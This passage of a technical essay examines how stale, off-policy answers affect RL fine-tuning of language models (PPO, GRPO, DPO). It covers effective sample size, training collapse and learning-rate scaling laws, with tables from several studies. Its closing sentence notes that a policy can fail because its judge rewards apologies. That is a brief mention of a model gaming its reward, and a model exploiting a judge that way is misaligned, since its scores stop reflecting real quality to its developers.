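Even online training often uses slightly old answers. Generating answers takes a long time, so many systems are asynchronous, with some processors generating answers while others update the policy. An answer may be several updates old by the time the policy trains on it. Because all the answers come from the same model, an experimenter can vary their staleness without changing their source, the prompts or the reward.

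Most work on this uses policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO. They raise or lower the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its advantage A, the amount by which its reward exceeds a baseline such as the average for that prompt. If an older policy μ wrote the answers, an importance weight w = π/μ can correct for the difference, as in the methods that reweight preference pairs:

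$$\text{update} \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(x,y)\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

With exact weights the average update is right, but individual updates become noisier. The effective sample size measures how much information a batch of B answers still contains:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals B, the number of answers, when all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 when one answer dominates. For example, if four answers have weights 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the first carries 80% of the weight. The weights sum to 10 and their squares to 65.5, so the ESS is 10²/65.5, or about 1.5. The variance of the update is roughly proportional to 1/ESS, so it is about 2.6 times as large as with equal weights.

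This lets chance affect the outcome in a way the theory of coverage did not account for. When one answer dominates a batch, the update depends on which answer the sampler happened to draw.

Small changes in the policy can reduce the effective size of a batch of long answers. If the log-ratio of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the effective size of a large batch of 1,000-token answers is about 67% of its actual size. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it is about 8%.

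### Which losses tolerate stale answers

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the comparison most directly relevant to DPO. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using a learned reward model for training and a larger one for the final evaluation. The policy generated enough answers for N updates, trained on them, and then generated more. At N = 1, every update used answers from the current policy, while at N = 64, the policy generated answers only four times in a run of 256 updates.

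PPO scored highest with fresh answers, but both PPO and RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method, got much worse as N grew. Online DPO was the most robust to this and the only method that learned a reasonable amount at N = 64. The decline was gradual, and N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar results. With PPO, stale answers slowed the policy's movement away from the starting model but did not change its win rate at a given distance from that model.

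Best-of-2 training, which imitates the better of two answers, also did badly with stale answers. Noukhovitch and colleagues infer that DPO may tolerate stale answers because it contrasts a chosen answer with a rejected one. This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, where the order of the answers mattered under IPO but not under imitation. However, shuffled data includes answers from later and better policies. With stale data, imitation can only copy the better answers of an older policy, and the model has few chances to improve on them when the data is rarely refreshed.

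Staleness harmed larger policies less. At 410 million parameters, the results for N = 16 and N = 32 were far from the best region, while at 2.8 billion even the results for N = 64 were close to it. Using a larger reward model did not reduce the harm from staleness. In a fully asynchronous run that trained on answers one update old, the 2.8-billion-parameter model matched ordinary online training and finished 25% sooner.

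### How stale training collapses

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose using the effective sample size as an early warning of training collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, using answers generated up to 10 updates earlier. They capped each importance weight at 8 to limit outliers, which had delayed collapse longer than the other stabilising methods they tried. The effective sample size still shrank and then collapsed. The divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the answers rose sharply, and reward and accuracy dropped sharply. A smaller model trained on school mathematics showed the same sequence.

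The warning is useful, but it does not prove that noisy updates cause the collapse. Effective sample size and divergence both measure how far the policy has moved from the one that generated the answers, so they would tend to change together even if noisy updates were not the cause.

Huang and colleagues also multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the ratio between the effective sample size and its value in on-policy training. If the on-policy batch had equal weights, the example with an effective size of 1.5 out of 4 would get 62% of the normal rate. They combined this with a baseline that reduces the variance of the update. With both changes, accuracy on a mathematics test was 71.6% with answers up to 10 updates old, compared with 72.0% with synchronous training, and training remained stable with answers up to 128 updates old.

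Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, looked at the direction of the updates. Successive gradients were almost at right angles in synchronous training, but often lined up when the answers were stale. A hundred unit steps end about 10 units from the start if their directions are unrelated, and 100 units away if they all point the same way. Their method, gradient alignment control, shrinks the part of each gradient that repeats the previous one and skips the update if the overlap is too large.

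They tested it with answers 16 updates old on seven sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Synchronous GRPO | Stale GRPO | Stale GRPO with alignment control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.9 | 21.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9 | 32.9 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 48.0 | 53.7 |

Without the correction, GRPO collapsed entirely when the answers were 32 updates old. The correction used the same two thresholds for every model, so it did not need retuning. It changes neither the answers nor their weights, so old data can support nearly the same final accuracy as fresh data if the optimiser compensates.

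Both studies leave open how staleness interacts with the learning rate. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 models on competition mathematics, with no correction for staleness beyond GRPO's usual clipped ratios. The policy that wrote the answers received new parameters every S updates. The table gives the number of updates before the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

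| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Two approximate laws fit the results, where η is the learning rate:

$$\eta_{\max}(S) \approx \frac{c_1}{S}, \qquad t_{\text{collapse}} \approx \frac{c_2}{\eta}$$

Every run in the table with Sη at or below 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run at or above 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed. Further runs of the 3B model narrowed the range for c₁ to between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. The product Sη matters because optimisers such as Adam take steps whose size depends mainly on the learning rate. Between refreshes, the policy can therefore move up to roughly Sη from the policy that generated its data, a distance that depends on the learning rate as well as the number of updates.

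The second law predicts when an unstable run will fail. Its constant, c₂, was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for the Llama models and 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ for Qwen3-8B. Lowering the learning rate can stabilize a run or only delay its collapse. At S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁷, the run still looked healthy after 300 updates but failed at update 320.

Of the evidence, these laws come closest to premise 3. As older answers moved the data further from the policy, the range of workable learning rates shrank in proportion, with all else fixed. Training became more sensitive to the learning rate, but the random seed made little difference. Most settings had only one run, but the 3B model at S = 32 was run with three seeds at each learning rate, and all three collapsed at the same recorded time.

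The agreement looks more exact than the measurement allows, because Song and colleagues recorded collapse only when the answer-writing policy received new parameters. At S = 32, every recorded time is therefore a multiple of 32. The second law also fits poorly with the results of Xu and colleagues, who changed only the staleness. Their Qwen3-1.7B runs collapsed after about 220, 150 and 130 updates when the answers were 8, 16 and 32 updates old, respectively. Under the law, these times should have been equal. Song and colleagues' theory allows for this difference, since staleness stops affecting the timing only once successive updates line up almost completely.

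Stale answers can slow learning without causing training to collapse. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, trained Qwen3-8B with different limits on the age of answers. Allowing older answers slowed early learning, most of all when the limit was 8 updates. They also distinguish between the age an answer gains while the model is writing it and while it waits to be used. Long answers age more during writing, so a rule that discards the oldest answers can remove the harder problems and bias training towards easy ones with short answers.

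### From policy gradients to DPO

The collapse studies used policy-gradient losses, and nearly all their rewards came from programs that check final answers. A correct solution stays correct however far the policy has moved, so a judge becoming less reliable cannot explain the collapses. The collapses are therefore good evidence that staleness itself can destabilise training.

The effective-sample-size explanation does not apply to ordinary DPO, which has no importance weights. DPO weights each pair by σ(−βΔ), which never exceeds 1, so no single pair can dominate a batch the way a weight of 8 can. Methods that add importance weights to DPO reintroduce the problem, which is one reason they cap or average the weights.

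The explanation based on distance is more general, because under any loss a higher learning rate or a longer interval between refreshes lets the policy move further from the answers it trains on. The instability that Lanchantin and colleagues saw on instructions at an interval of 100 updates fits this loosely, but they did not vary the learning rate with the interval. The fitted constants do not transfer, however. DPO tolerated stale answers better than PPO in summarisation and better than GRPO in *Humanline*, so DPO's threshold could be much higher or its failure more gradual. Nobody has published the equivalent grid of refresh intervals and learning rates for DPO.

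### Sensitivity removed and sensitivity added

Refreshing the data more often widens the range of learning rates that work, at least for GRPO. Under the fitted law, refreshing every 8 updates instead of every 32 allows a rate about four times as high. Fresh data also avoids repeated training on the same pairs, which made some offline results depend heavily on when training stopped. Training can get most of this benefit without being fully on-policy, since answers one or two updates old did about as well as new ones.

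But training on fresh answers makes the result depend on how the judge scores answers it has never seen. The engineer must also choose how many rounds to run, which model to start each round from, which reference model to use and how much old data the judge should keep. In the experiments here, the choice of reference model alone changed the win rate by almost 9 points, and continuing from a damaged policy could make early mistakes permanent. Premise 4 is therefore right about the mismatch between data and policy but wrong about sensitivity as a whole. A run on fresh answers may tolerate a higher learning rate and still fail because its judge gives high scores to apologies.
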